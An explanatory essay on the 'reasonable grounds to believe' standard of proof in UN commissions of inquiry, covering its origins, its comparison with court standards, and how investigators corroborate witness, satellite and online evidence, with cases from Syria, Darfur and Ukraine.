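# The "Reasonable Grounds to Believe" Standard in UN Commissions of Inquiry

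## What UN commissions of inquiry do and what a standard of proof is

A United Nations commission of inquiry is a temporary body of independent experts that investigates alleged violations of human rights or the laws of war under a mandate from a UN organ. Some are called "fact-finding missions", and the two names are interchangeable. They are not courts and cannot convict anyone. Most state their findings at a level of certainty called "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than what a criminal court needs to convict. Much of the dispute over their reports is about how far to rely on findings made at that level.

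The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, for example, investigated a chemical bomb that killed at least 83 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. In its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* later that year, it found "reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces attacked" the town with a sarin bomb at around 6.45 in the morning, and classed the attack as a war crime.

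This finding was more than an accusation, because the commission's investigators had conducted 43 interviews with victims, eyewitnesses and medical workers and had studied satellite images and photographs of bomb remnants. The commission had also considered and rejected the Syrian and Russian account that an air strike at 11.30 hit a terrorist chemical weapons depot, partly because victims began to appear hours earlier. But Syria had denied the commission access and had not answered its request for information. No judge had examined the evidence, and the finding was not binding.

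### Who creates the commissions and what they produce

Several UN organs can create a commission, though most commissions now come from the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), guidance for such bodies from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), gives examples from other organs. The Security Council set up the inquiries on the former Yugoslavia in 1992 and on Darfur in 2004, the General Assembly set up a group of experts on Cambodia in 1997, and the Secretary-General set up a commission on the September 2009 killings in Guinea. Between 1992 and 2015, OHCHR supported or fielded close to 50 such bodies. Harwood (2018), in *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, counted more than thirty UN inquiries into atrocities alone.

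A commission usually has three or five members, an odd number so that a vote can settle a disagreement. Members serve in a personal capacity and sign a declaration that they will not take instructions from any government. Many are lawyers or judges. The retired Indian judge S. Muralidhar, for example, leads the commission that accused Israel of genocide in Gaza in a report to the General Assembly in October 2026 (Bakshi, 2026, *Israel Must End War Crimes In Occupied Palestinian Territory*). According to OHCHR, most members receive travel allowances but no salary. Bassiouni (2001), in *Appraising UN Justice-Related Fact-Finding Missions*, described the appointments as lucrative and as favours that governments sought for their own nationals. He had chaired the Yugoslavia commission and wrote fourteen years before the OHCHR guidance, so he may have been describing an earlier practice. A secretariat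 of investigators, legal advisers and analysts supports the members, with weapons or forensic experts when needed.

These temporary commissions vary widely in how long they last. The 2011 commission on Côte d'Ivoire had about six weeks to investigate and write its report. The 1994 Rwanda commission lasted three months and made a single week-long visit to the country. Bassiouni called its function "essentially window dressing" because the Security Council wanted a commission to recommend a tribunal and needed time to organise one. The Syria commission has existed since August 2011, and in March 2026 the Human Rights Council extended it for another year, along with the inquiries on Ukraine, South Sudan and Belarus, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026). A longer mandate does not guarantee enough staff. By August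 2025, the UN's cash shortage had left investigative mechanisms with about half their staff on average, according to GCHRAGD's *Implications of the UN Liquidity and Budgetary Crisis* (2025).

The commission publishes a report at the end of its work or at intervals during it. Its members present the report to the organ that created the commission. In the Human Rights Council, states then respond, with some supporting the findings and others attacking the method. UN rules limit most reports to 10,700 words, so commissions often put the evidence in annexes. One Syria report was 26 pages long, with 105 pages of annexes. A commission may address recommendations to the government concerned, to other states or to the Security Council. It can urge the Council to refer a situation to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals.

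### What a court has that a commission lacks

Unlike a court, a UN commission of inquiry cannot order a witness to appear or a ministry to hand over a file, or punish a refusal. Harwood observes that, because it lacks coercive powers, a commission depends on the cooperation of states, often including the state under investigation. This weakness comes from the international setting rather than from inquiry as a method, since inquiries under national law may have coercive powers, as Australia's royal commissions do.

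A commission may work on a state's territory only with the government's consent, even though OHCHR's standard terms of reference include free movement throughout the country and unhindered entry to all places. In 2013 the Human Rights Council could only urge North Korea to let its commission in. Myanmar refused entry to the members of the fact-finding mission the Council created in 2017.

Commissions of inquiry also hold no trial. In an essay reprinted in Alston's *International Human Rights* (2024), the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret regards this as a serious weakness. In court, each side introduces evidence and challenges the other's, and the judge may exclude some of it. In an inquiry, the investigators find the evidence themselves, decide how much weight to give it, and face no opposing counsel. Mégret cites a suggestion that as many as half of the testimonies before international criminal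 tribunals are unreliable, even though those witnesses speak under oath and are cross-examined, and he asks what that implies for interviews without either safeguard.

Commissions have partial substitutes. They increasingly put allegations to the accused party before publishing, and some have sent a draft for comment. If a government does not answer their questions, they can still test what its officials have said in public, as they did with the depot story at Khan Shaykhun. Mégret thinks a government's absence seems to make a mission's work easier but eventually damages the mission's authority. He is probably right about the damage, though a government that refuses to answer has little basis for complaining that nobody heard its side.

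The lack of a defence matters more for individuals, and commissions have mostly responded by not publishing names. OHCHR reports that, up to 2015, only the commissions on Guinea and Timor-Leste had published the names of alleged perpetrators. Others gave a confidential list to the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner. The Darfur commission said it kept names confidential to protect the suspects' rights and the witnesses' safety, and because it had no investigative or prosecutorial powers.

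Finally, a judgment binds the parties to the case. A commission's report has no direct legal effect, and any government may reject it.

### What a standard of proof is for

A standard of proof is the degree of conviction that a fact-finder must reach before stating something as a finding. A higher standard makes the fact-finder less likely to blame an innocent party but more likely to leave true accusations unconfirmed. Criminal courts accept many missed convictions because a wrongful conviction puts an innocent person in prison. A commission does not imprison anyone, and its report often serves as the starting point for a fuller investigation, so there is a case for a lower standard. However, a party that a commission wrongly blames suffers in reputation and has no appeal.

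The usual standards of proof can be ranked from lowest to highest, and a simple theft can illustrate them. Suppose one person stole goods from a locked warehouse, and three people hold keys to it.

- **Reasonable suspicion** needs some concrete, reliable information that a person may be involved. All three keyholders can be under it at once.
- **Reasonable grounds to believe** needs a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that a particular keyholder did it. Perhaps a neighbour saw her van at the door and a dealer says she sold him the goods. She may still have a good answer.
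- **Balance of probabilities** is the usual standard in civil suits. The fact-finder weighs everything on both sides, her answer included, and concludes that she more likely than not took the goods. Only one of the three can meet this test.
- **Clear and convincing evidence** makes her guilt highly probable, well beyond more likely than not. American courts require it before they commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will.
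- **Beyond reasonable doubt** is the standard for a criminal conviction. No reasonable explanation remains in which she is innocent.

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has its own demanding standard for charges such as genocide and must be "fully convinced" that they are true.

UN practice is less orderly than the ladder. OHCHR lists "reasonable suspicion" and "reasonable grounds to believe" together as the standards commissions most commonly adopt, and the balance of probabilities as less common. A UN study of crimes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo defined reasonable suspicion as requiring reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, that indicated an event had happened. The Syria commission defined reasonable grounds in nearly the same way. OHCHR also classifies the 2010 mission on Israel's interception of an aid flotilla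 as using the balance of probabilities, although the mission's members wrote that they "felt sure of their conclusions", which is closer to what an English judge tells a criminal jury. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how much proof a commission required, and OHCHR wants every commission to explain its standard in its report.

News coverage can present a finding as meeting a lower standard of proof than the one investigators applied. In September 2026, UN investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes against civilians in Iran, but AFP headlined its story *US suspected of war crimes in Iran, govt repression rising* (2026), and suspicion is a lower standard.

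OHCHR adds that the choice of standard may depend on the information a commission can obtain. A commission can therefore choose a lower standard because it could not enter the country, not only because the evidence is weak.

### The burden of proof and the quality of a source

The standard of proof is different from the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce the proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries this burden, and if the prosecution fails to meet it, the accused is acquitted, even without offering a defence. A commission has no prosecutor or defendant, so in effect it carries the burden itself and should make no finding where the information is too weak.

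Questions about the burden of proof still come up. In March 2017 an American air strike hit a building in a mosque complex at Al-Jinah in Syria and killed 38 people. A mosque loses its protection under the laws of war if fighters use it for military purposes, and the US military said that al-Qaida leaders had been meeting there. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria noted that the Americans had released no details to prove this. If the commission had stopped there, it would have placed the burden on the United States. But it also interviewed residents, relatives and first responders, who described a regular religious gathering, and it conceded that some members of an armed group might have attended. It eventually found that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and had not even understood that the target was part of a mosque. This finding did not depend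 on who was in the building.

OHCHR tells investigators to assess the reliability of a source separately from the validity of the information. An honest witness can misremember, for example. In OHCHR's sample record, an official of a prison staff union hands over a confidential report on conditions in a jail. The investigator rates the official's reliability as medium, because he has inside access but may be biased, and notes separately that the document seems authentic and may need corroboration, meaning support from another independent and reliable source. Investigators make these assessments before applying the standard of proof, which concerns the whole body of information behind a finding.

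### Event, law and responsibility

A single sentence in a commission's report can contain several findings. OHCHR separates three levels of analysis: whether the event happened, whether it broke the law, and who was responsible. The Khan Shaykhun finding covers all three: that a sarin bomb fell on the town, that its use was a war crime, and that Syrian forces dropped it. The evidence differs from level to level. Victims' symptoms and laboratory samples pointed to sarin, while the case against Syrian forces rested heavily on the aircraft being a Sukhoi 22, which nobody else in the war was flying.

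A commission can establish that a crime occurred without establishing who committed it. Eleven days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, a vehicle bomb at Al-Rashidin killed at least 96 people, most of them evacuees from two besieged towns. The same commission had no doubt that the explosion occurred and called it a war crime against civilians. It saw signs that an armed opposition group was behind the attack, but said it had too little information to identify the perpetrator.

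A standard of proof is awkward to apply at the legal level because it measures confidence in facts. Whether those facts amount to a war crime also depends on what the law means, and a commission can misread the law however good its evidence is. The 1899 Hague Convention, an early treaty on inquiries between states, limited their reports to a statement of facts. UN commissions also apply the law, and Mégret warns that this exposes them to the charge of "adjudication lite", because a fact-finding report may skip the question of what counts as a crime against humanity, which tribunals discuss at length.

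A finding of responsibility can concern an army or a person. The Syria commission applied the "reasonable grounds" standard both to whether an incident happened and to which warring party was responsible. The Darfur commission stated a more tentative test for individuals, that a person "may reasonably be suspected" of involvement in a crime. Mégret points out that forensic evidence can be strong on whether people died or suffered torture but weak on who inside a complex organisation was to blame. The Khan Shaykhun finding blames Syrian forces but does not name the pilot or the officer who gave the order.

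## How commissions came to use "reasonable grounds to believe" and what it requires

UN commissions had no shared standard of proof at first. Most now use "reasonable grounds to believe" to decide whether an event such as a massacre took place. This wording grew out of a test for deciding whom to suspect of a crime and reached its present form between 2005 and 2014, though some commissions in those years used other standards, including higher ones.

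### How the wording changed

The Commission on the Truth for El Salvador, a UN-sponsored body that reported in 1993 on the country's civil war, graded its findings by the strength of the evidence, so readers could see how sure it was of each accusation. "Overwhelming" evidence was conclusive or highly convincing, "substantial" evidence was very solid, and "sufficient" evidence meant that more of the evidence supported the finding than contradicted it. Even this lowest grade amounted to a balance of probabilities. The commission found "substantial evidence", for example, that René Emilio Ponce, by then the defence minister, had ordered the killing of the Jesuit priest Ignacio Ellacuría in 1989.

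Later commissions mostly stated a single threshold. OHCHR collected many of their wordings in its 2015 guidance.

| Inquiry and year of report | Applied to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Darfur (2005), Timor-Leste (2006) | Persons | Reliable material that "tends to show that a person may reasonably be suspected" |
| Guinea (2009) | Persons | "Independently verified evidence" to demonstrate the same kind of suspicion |
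| Gaza (2009) | Facts | "Sufficient information of a credible and reliable nature" |
| Congo mapping exercise (2010) | Events | Reliable material "tending to show that an incident or event did happen" |
| Flotilla (2010) | All matters | Evidence that left all members "sure of their conclusions" |
| Libya (2012) | Violations | "Balance of probabilities" |
| Syria (2012) | Events | "A reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information" |
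| North Korea (2014) | Events and patterns | Similar, adding what an "ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe" |

The Darfur test was undemanding because the commission was preparing work for a prosecutor. It gave the Secretary-General a sealed list of 51 names, and about two months later the Security Council referred Darfur to the ICC. To put someone on that list, the commission needed good cause for a prosecutor to investigate the person, but did not have to believe that the person was guilty.

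The Congo mapping exercise, a UN survey of crimes committed between 1993 and 2003, kept the Darfur commission's phrase about reliable material "consistent with other verified circumstances" but applied it to incidents instead of people. The Syria commission adapted the Congo text and raised the label from suspicion to reasonable grounds, but its definition was, if anything, looser, because it required consistency only with other information, which did not have to be verified. The difference may only be one of wording, since both teams had to corroborate what they reported.

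The commission on North Korea added a requirement that a sensible person with the same material would also have reason to believe, so the commissioners' own belief is not enough. American arrest law has long used a similar test. The commission's chair, Michael Kirby, was an Australian common-law judge, which may explain the similarity. In *People v. Morfield* (1964), a New York court equated "reasonable grounds" with grounds that would "induce an ordinarily prudent and cautious man" to believe that someone was committing an offence. The state had changed its law the year before. Previously, an officer without a warrant could arrest for a crime actually "committed or attempted in his presence". Under the new law, reasonable grounds to believe that such a crime was occurring were enough, so an arrest could be lawful even if the officer was mistaken about the crime. Likewise, a commission can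 honestly meet its standard and still be mistaken.

Commissions could choose a higher standard, as the flotilla and Libya inquiries did. The flotilla mission decided matters on the "preponderance" of the evidence, the American term for balance of probabilities, and on its quality, and it also wanted every member to feel sure. The Libya commission said it was not seeking the proof needed for a criminal conviction and chose the civil standard, although it was investigating a war.

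Neither became the model, and OHCHR's guidance left the choice of standard to each commission. But OHCHR also advises new commissions on method and sets up their secretariats, which has probably spread the wording more effectively than a rule would have. In 2018 the Myanmar mission used wording similar to that of the North Korea commission, with more stress on first-hand information. The Syria commission was still using "reasonable grounds" in its 2017 findings on Khan Shaykhun, and the investigators on Iran were still using it in September 2026.

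### Why commissions chose a low threshold

OHCHR rules out the criminal standard because commissions do not have to establish guilt, but that reason does not rule out the balance of probabilities. Civil courts do not establish guilt either, yet they require a claim to be more likely than not, so a standard lower than theirs needs further justification.

One justification for the standard is that commissions cannot compel evidence and often cannot enter the country. Under a high standard, a government could avoid an adverse finding by closing its border and saying nothing. This is a good reason not to require proof at the criminal standard. A lower threshold lets a commission publish a finding without the missing evidence, some of which might have helped the accused side, but it does not make the finding more likely to be true.

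A lack of cooperation does not always force a commission to use the lowest standard. Israel refused to cooperate with the flotilla mission, but the mission's members still wanted to be sure of their findings. Their subject was narrow, the boarding of a few ships, and they interviewed more than a hundred witnesses. An inquiry into years of abuse in closed prison camps could hardly expect to reach the same certainty.

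A report that only starts a fuller investigation can also rest on less proof, and the Darfur report is a good example. But this is a weak defence of a low standard when no fuller investigation is likely to follow. Aksenova and Bergsmo (2015) explain the growing use of fact-finding partly by the "stark limitations" of international criminal justice, which concentrates on individuals and specific charges. If they are right, governments often turn to a commission when no court is likely to deal with the whole situation, and the commission's finding may be the only one for many years.

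The argument that commissions can use a lower standard of proof because they imprison nobody is stronger for some findings than for others. A finding of genocide harms a government much more than a finding that one shell hit a school, and an officer named in a report may lose his career before any court hears his case. A single threshold for the whole report does not account for these differences.

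The closest legal comparison is the arrest warrant. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, the prosecutor needs a "reasonable basis to proceed" to open an investigation. Judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime to order an arrest, and "substantial grounds to believe" it to send the case to trial. So a commission that applies its standard properly should have enough evidence to justify an investigation, but not necessarily enough to justify a trial.

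The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) had a procedure even closer to a commission's work. When an accused person remained at large, its judges could review the evidence in his absence and decide whether there were reasonable grounds for believing that he had committed the crimes charged. A 1996 ICTY transcript records such a hearing for Ivica Rajić, whom prosecutors accused of ordering an attack on the Bosnian village of Stupni Do. The prosecutor had added more than 500 pages of evidence. The judges could not convict Rajić at this hearing. He later came before the tribunal and pleaded guilty in 2005. A state or army that a commission blames may never get a later hearing.

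The tribunal's judges used a different test to confirm an indictment. ICTY's *Trial Chambers* gives one definition: whether the evidence, if accepted, could satisfy a reasonable court of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judge Orie noted that this was not the ICC's test for arrest. Under the indictment test, judges assume that the evidence is true and check whether it covers the whole crime, whereas reasonable grounds concern whether the evidence should be believed. Dozens of credible accounts can therefore give a commission reasonable grounds to believe that a massacre happened but not support an indictment of a general, if none of them shows who gave the order.

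### Wilkinson's case for a higher starting point

Stephen Wilkinson, a legal researcher, proposed that missions start from the balance of probabilities. His 2014 study came out of the Geneva Academy's *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding*, a project that compared UN missions with the work of regional bodies and non-governmental organisations. He set out four levels of certainty and attached a percentage to each:

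- reasonable suspicion, 40 per cent
- balance of probabilities, 51 per cent
- clear and convincing evidence, 60 per cent
- overwhelming evidence, 80 per cent

This scale does not list "reasonable grounds to believe" separately. OHCHR groups it with reasonable suspicion, which suggests that it belongs at that level. If so, a commission could publish a finding that it considers less likely than not to be true.

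The Geneva Academy chose to study bodies whose task is, to some extent, to make legal adjudications. The main attraction of Wilkinson's proposal is that a body that publicly says a state broke the law should at least think it more likely than not that the events happened. The Libya commission had already adopted this standard, so the proposal was realistic.

The percentages are harder to defend. Few lawyers would put clear and convincing evidence as low as 60 per cent. C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges for a 1982 article, and on average they put it at about 75 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90. Also, nobody can measure the strength of a refugee's testimony to the nearest per cent. The figures are most useful for ranking the levels and for showing that the lowest is below 50 per cent.

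Wilkinson also wanted missions to state how certain they were of particular findings, as El Salvador's commission had done. Missions usually apply the same phrase to all their findings, so an attack supported by dozens of witnesses, satellite images and weapon remnants may be described in the same terms as a killing known from a few consistent accounts. The threshold is a minimum, and readers cannot tell from the phrase how far a finding exceeds it.

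When a commission grades its findings, an accused government will quote the weakest grade as if it applied to the whole report, and survivors may take a low grade to mean that the commission doubted them. These are problems of presentation, though, and leaving readers unable to tell the strong findings from the marginal ones is worse.

Wilkinson would also vary the standard with a mission's circumstances. A long mandate, good access and enough staff make a higher standard achievable, while a grave accusation or a named suspect makes one more necessary. An inquiry with six weeks to warn of continuing killings could reasonably accept a lower one. These considerations can conflict. The gravest crimes may occur in a closed country, where a high standard is harder to meet because investigators lack access. Wilkinson (2014), in *Finding the Facts*, drew on extensive interviews with practitioners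 to examine such dilemmas, and treated them as both practical and theoretical problems.

### Whether "reasonable grounds" means more than 50 per cent

National courts that use the phrase have not settled what it requires. A Canadian judge, quoted in Alexi's *What is the legal test for establishing reasonable grounds*, placed it below the balance of probabilities and called it "a bona fide belief in a serious possibility based on credible evidence". An appeal court upheld his decision in 2000. Yet the Supreme Court of Canada had described reasonable grounds in 1993 as "credibly based probability", according to Alexi's *What is the test for reasonable grounds*, and "probability" may suggest something more likely than not. *The Suspicious Distinction between Reasonable Suspicion and Reasonable Grounds to Believe* (Skolnik, 2016) found that the difference between reasonable grounds and the lower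 standard of reasonable suspicion was confused and hard to articulate, despite a series of Supreme Court rulings meant to clarify it.

American practice suggests that the standard requires a probability slightly below 50 per cent. The New York court in *People v. Morfield* treated reasonable grounds as roughly the same as "probable cause", the usual American threshold for an arrest, and the judges in McCauliff's survey put probable cause at about 45 per cent on average. In the 2010 case of Sudan's then president, Omar al-Bashir, the ICC's Appeals Chamber held that judges can issue an arrest warrant without finding that guilt is the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence.

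Ordinary language suggests otherwise, since someone who believes that an army shelled a town normally thinks it more likely than not that it did. The North Korea commission's formula is slightly weaker, because it refers to having *reason to believe*, and a person can have some reason to believe each of two incompatible accounts.

If either government forces or rebels must have fired a shell, and the evidence is evenly divided, a 45 per cent threshold would give a commission reasonable grounds to blame both sides, and publishing both findings would be absurd. A commission that blames one side has normally compared the rival accounts and found one better, as the Syria commission did when it rejected the claim that an air strike had hit a chemical weapons depot at Khan Shaykhun. Most findings about responsibility are therefore probably more than 50 per cent likely to be true on the evidence,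 though the standard as usually defined does not guarantee this.

Commissions seldom explain why they give no figure, but there are plausible reasons. If the stated threshold were 45 per cent, any accused government could reply that the commission was willing to publish claims it thought probably false. If it were above 50 per cent, critics could object that the commission had weighed a case in which one side never took part. Commissioners from different legal traditions may also find it easier to agree on a phrase than on a number.

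A single percentage would also hide how complete the evidence is. Suppose every refugee interviewed in a neighbouring country describes the same attack, and the commission is 90 per cent sure their account is accurate. The army's radio logs, which the commission has not seen, might strengthen that view or overturn it. A court that had examined the logs might also be 90 per cent sure, but new evidence would be less likely to change its conclusion. To judge a finding, a reader needs to know both how convinced the commission was and what it could not examine.

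### Naming individuals

Early commissions did not consistently raise their standard before naming people, even though an error does more harm when it attaches to a named person. El Salvador's commission named more than forty people and graded the strength of its evidence. The Timor-Leste and Guinea commissions published names on the basis of reasonable suspicion, and the Darfur commission used the same standard for its sealed list.

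Publishing a person's name at that level of proof is defensible if the report makes clear that the person is a suspect. The Guinea commission named the country's military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara, among those it suspected of being responsible for the 2009 massacre, and in 2024 a Guinean court convicted him of crimes against humanity. But one conviction does not show that the standard is reliable for everyone else on such lists, and headlines tend not to distinguish suspects from perpetrators.

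The UN's 2005 principles on combating impunity focus on procedure, calling on a commission to try to corroborate information that implicates a person before naming him publicly, and to let him give his version at a hearing or in writing. Wilkinson's approach adds a higher standard of proof for such findings. Requiring more evidence reduces the risk that the commission has misinterpreted what it has, while a chance to reply may reveal an alibi or a forged order that its investigators would never have found. A commission that can provide neither protection has good reason to keep the name confidential and pass it to a prosecutor.

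### Findings with several parts

A standard of proof can also mislead when a conclusion depends on several facts at once. Suppose a commission investigates whether a government knowingly bombed a clinic. It is 70 per cent confident that the building was a working clinic, 70 per cent confident that the bomb came from a government aircraft, and 70 per cent confident that the air force knew what the building was. Each fact comfortably passes the balance of probabilities. If the three are independent, so that the truth of one makes the others no more or less likely, the probability that all three are true is:

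0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.343

The commission should therefore be only about 34 per cent confident in the full accusation, although it has good grounds for every part. If it were 51 per cent confident in each part, its confidence in the whole would fall to about 13 per cent. It would have to be about 80 per cent confident in each part to be just over 50 per cent confident in the whole.

The facts in an accusation are often connected. Evidence that the air force had a policy of attacking clinics, for example, would make several parts of the accusation more likely. If three parts are each 70 per cent likely, the probability that all three are true can range from 10 per cent, if they tend to exclude one another, to 70 per cent, if they are all true or all false together. The commission cannot calculate that probability from the separate figures alone, so it has to apply its standard to the complete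 accusation as well as to each part. Few reports show that step. Civil courts face the same difficulty, which lawyers call the conjunction problem, when they decide each element of a claim separately.

A commission can be much surer that soldiers killed civilians on a large scale than that they killed any particular person. Suppose it has recorded 100 separate killings and is 70 per cent confident in each. At least one record is almost certainly wrong, but if the errors are independent, the chance that at least 50 of the killings occurred is above 99.9 per cent. This calculation depends on the errors being independent. If most of the accounts came through one interpreter or one activist network, a single fault could affect them all.

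## How investigators gather, check and corroborate information

A commission can best catch a problem that affects many accounts, such as dozens of interviews relying on the same interpreter, while it is still collecting information. Investigators therefore record the source of each piece of information and look for independent support before relying on it. The UN inquiry into Russian drone attacks in the Ukrainian province of Kherson shows most of the steps between an early report and a published finding.

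On 13 August 2024 the province's governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, wrote on Telegram that Russian forces had attacked the region with drones about 3,300 times in thirty days, killing seven people and injuring 112. He was an official of one side in the war, and some of the drones may have been targeting soldiers. Nine months later, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians.

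### From a first report to an interview

OHCHR recommends a written collection plan listing the information investigators need, who may have it, how to obtain it, who will obtain it and by when. In its example on prison conditions, one investigator asks the ministry for inspection reports, another interviews prison staff and a third searches the press, each with a deadline.

The law determines much of what investigators need to establish. A handbook for commissions by HPCR (2015), a Harvard research programme, gives the example of an attacker's duty to take precautions. To judge whether an army met that duty, investigators must find out what was practically possible before the attack. In Kherson, the commission needed to know whether the victims were visibly civilian, whether soldiers were nearby and what the drone operators could see.

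The commission interviewed 91 people from the affected area, including victims, witnesses, medical staff and local officials. A 47-year-old woman from the settlement of Antonivka said two drones approached while she was walking her dog in January 2025. She tried to hide under a bush, but explosives landed on either side of her and left her with a concussion and shrapnel wounds.

OHCHR tells investigators to interview witnesses in private, since witnesses who hear one another may adjust their accounts, and some may fear retaliation. The interviewer lets the witness tell the story in her own words, then asks more specific questions without suggesting an answer. The interviewer should ask how she knows each fact, because people can mix what they saw with what neighbours told them. The interviewer also asks for medical records, photographs and the names of anyone else who was there. Contradictions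 do not necessarily mean she is lying, since trauma can also make an account inconsistent.

Investigators need a witness's informed consent to use her account, and consent to one use does not cover another. For example, she may let the commission publish her account anonymously but not share her statement with the ICC. Even if she agrees to both, the commission may withhold the statement when sharing it would put her at considerable risk. These limits protect witnesses, but they may also keep some of the evidence behind a finding from ever reaching a court.

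Investigators who prepare evidence for criminal cases spend longer on each witness. According to *Bulletin Issue 16* (2026), staff of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar interview witnesses over several days, almost always in person, and produce detailed signed statements. They added more than 30 such statements in 2025, along with over 117,000 items of information of all kinds. A commission with only a few weeks could not interview many people this way.

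### Grading and corroborating an account

Investigators give each item a unique number and record when and where they obtained it, who supplied it and who received it. For documents, photographs and videos, they enter these details in what OHCHR calls an information report, along with the separate grades for the source and the information. The governor's Telegram post shows why both grades are useful. He probably had access to casualty records, but he also had an interest in publicising Russian attacks, so a cautious investigator might rate his reliability as medium. Death certificates could confirm the seven deaths. It would be much harder to confirm 3,300 drone attacks, or to tell how many targeted soldiers.

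The next step is corroboration. OHCHR's rule applies whatever standard of proof a commission has adopted:

- Investigators should aim to support any piece of information with concurring information from "two other independent and reliable sources", which makes three sources in all.
- If the first source is primary and reliable, one additional independent and reliable source may be enough. This may be the investigator's own direct observation.
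- Where sexual violence or torture leaves no second source, investigators may check whether the details of the victim's account fit what is generally known about the incident, and whether the incident fits a pattern of similar ones.

A primary source, such as a victim or eyewitness, has direct knowledge of an event, while a secondary source passes on information from others. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) studied UN reports published since 2015 and concluded that secondary sources alone could not meet the "reasonable grounds" standard, however many there were.

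Investigators can corroborate an account with their own observations, such as damage at a site or injuries on a body, or with first-hand accounts from other victims, eyewitnesses or perpetrators. They can also use maps, satellite images, medical records, official documents, videos of known origin, and second-hand accounts from credible sources such as doctors and experienced non-governmental organisations (NGOs). For example, a hospital record of shrapnel wounds would support the Antonivka woman's account of her injuries, and footage from the drone could show that its operator had seen a civilian. A neighbour's account would not corroborate hers if the neighbour had only heard the story from her.

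The allowance for cases of sexual violence and torture is necessary because these crimes often happen without a neutral witness. It is also the weakest part of the rule. Scars can be consistent with torture without showing who caused them. An account that matches known details is weak evidence if the press has already published those details, and much stronger if only a former prisoner would know them, such as the layout of a secret cell block. Reasoning from a pattern becomes circular if investigators accept each account only because it resembles the others, so at least some accounts need outside support, such as medical records or a guard's testimony.

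### Why three sources may amount to one

A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. The figures are illustrative. Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent probability, that soldiers burned a particular village. Suppose also that a witness is four times as likely to say the soldiers did it if they did than if they did not. Her account then multiplies the odds by four. With three independent witnesses, the odds become:

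1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of about 94 per cent. But if three people are all repeating what one source told them, investigators have only one piece of evidence:

1/4 × 4 = 1

Those are even odds, or 50 per cent. Two independent witnesses would raise the probability to 80 per cent, so two independent sources are stronger evidence than any number of people repeating a single source. If the odds had started at 1 to 100, three independent witnesses would raise the probability to only 39 per cent, so an allegation that initially seems very unlikely needs more support.

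NGOs can unintentionally make one source look like several. They often reach victims first, and commissions use their contacts to find witnesses. A survivor may therefore appear in two NGO reports and a newspaper article before a UN investigator interviews her, and a careless analyst would count four sources. To avoid this, investigators have to trace each account back to the person who first gave it, which is difficult when an NGO has promised that person anonymity. The problem remains even in a large archive, because many items can come from the same source. By 2026 the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar had collected more than 28 million items from over 1,600 sources and information providers, an average of roughly 17,500 items each.

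Witnesses in exile raise a different problem because they select themselves. People who fled an army may have suffered more from it than people who stayed, and the refugees most willing to talk may be the angriest. If 80 of 100 refugees describe beatings in custody, that is strong evidence that guards beat prisoners, but not that they beat 80 per cent of all prisoners. OHCHR advises commissions to collect testimony from all sections of the population. Commissions can also look for people who left for unrelated reasons, such as work or study. While the border stays closed, however, exile testimony is still better evidence that abuses happened than of how common they were.

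### What images, documents and insiders can show

Satellite images come from outside the conflict, and comparing two of them can narrow down the date of an event. In one of OHCHR's examples, a mosque is standing on 8 March 2011 and in ruins on 14 March. The images do not show who destroyed it or whether fighters were using it. Investigators also need a rough date and place from someone else to know which images to obtain. Satellite images show scale particularly well. The South Sudan commission used them to count about 7,345 damaged or destroyed structures in parts of one state, as Ali and colleagues report.

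In Kherson, the best evidence of intent was footage from the drones' cameras, which Russian Telegram channels had published. Unlike a bystander's video of an explosion, this footage let the commission see what the operators saw. The commission reviewed hundreds of these videos and found that the targets were visibly civilian. But the channels chose which attacks to publish, so the footage does not show what share of all drone attacks hit civilians.

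Documents such as military orders and personnel records can connect a crime to a commander, which victims can rarely do. But someone may plant a forgery for investigators to find, perhaps in an abandoned barracks. OHCHR suggests asking a local person who knows the official format to check for a missing stamp or misplaced signature. Even a genuine order does not prove that soldiers carried it out.

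Insiders can explain who gave orders and how, but they may want to protect themselves or blame a rival, so their testimony is most useful when it leads investigators to evidence they can check. The Libya commission interviewed detained senior officials of Muammar Gaddafi's government, who described the command structures of the security forces. Some also confirmed what victims had said.

### Checking material from the internet

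Much of the evidence in recent inquiries comes from public websites and social media. The main guide to handling it is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center. Under this protocol, investigators search for material, decide whether it is worth collecting, then capture, preserve, verify and analyse it, often repeating these steps. They also need to consider what may be missing online, since a search for evidence of rape, for example, may turn up little about male victims or rape within marriage.

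Investigators have to save online material quickly because platforms often delete graphic footage. For possible use in court, they should save at least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the whole page. They also compute a hash value, a string of characters that will change if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since collection, but doesn't show that it was genuine to begin with.

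Verification covers the source, the file and its content:

- **Source analysis** asks who first posted the item and whether the account's other posts fit. Investigators may find only the earliest copy still online, since people may have shared the item privately before that.
- **Technical analysis** looks for signs of editing and for metadata, information in the file about when, where and how someone made it. Social media platforms often remove metadata.
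- **Content analysis** compares buildings and landscape with maps to find the location, a process called geolocation, and uses clues such as shadows to estimate the time.

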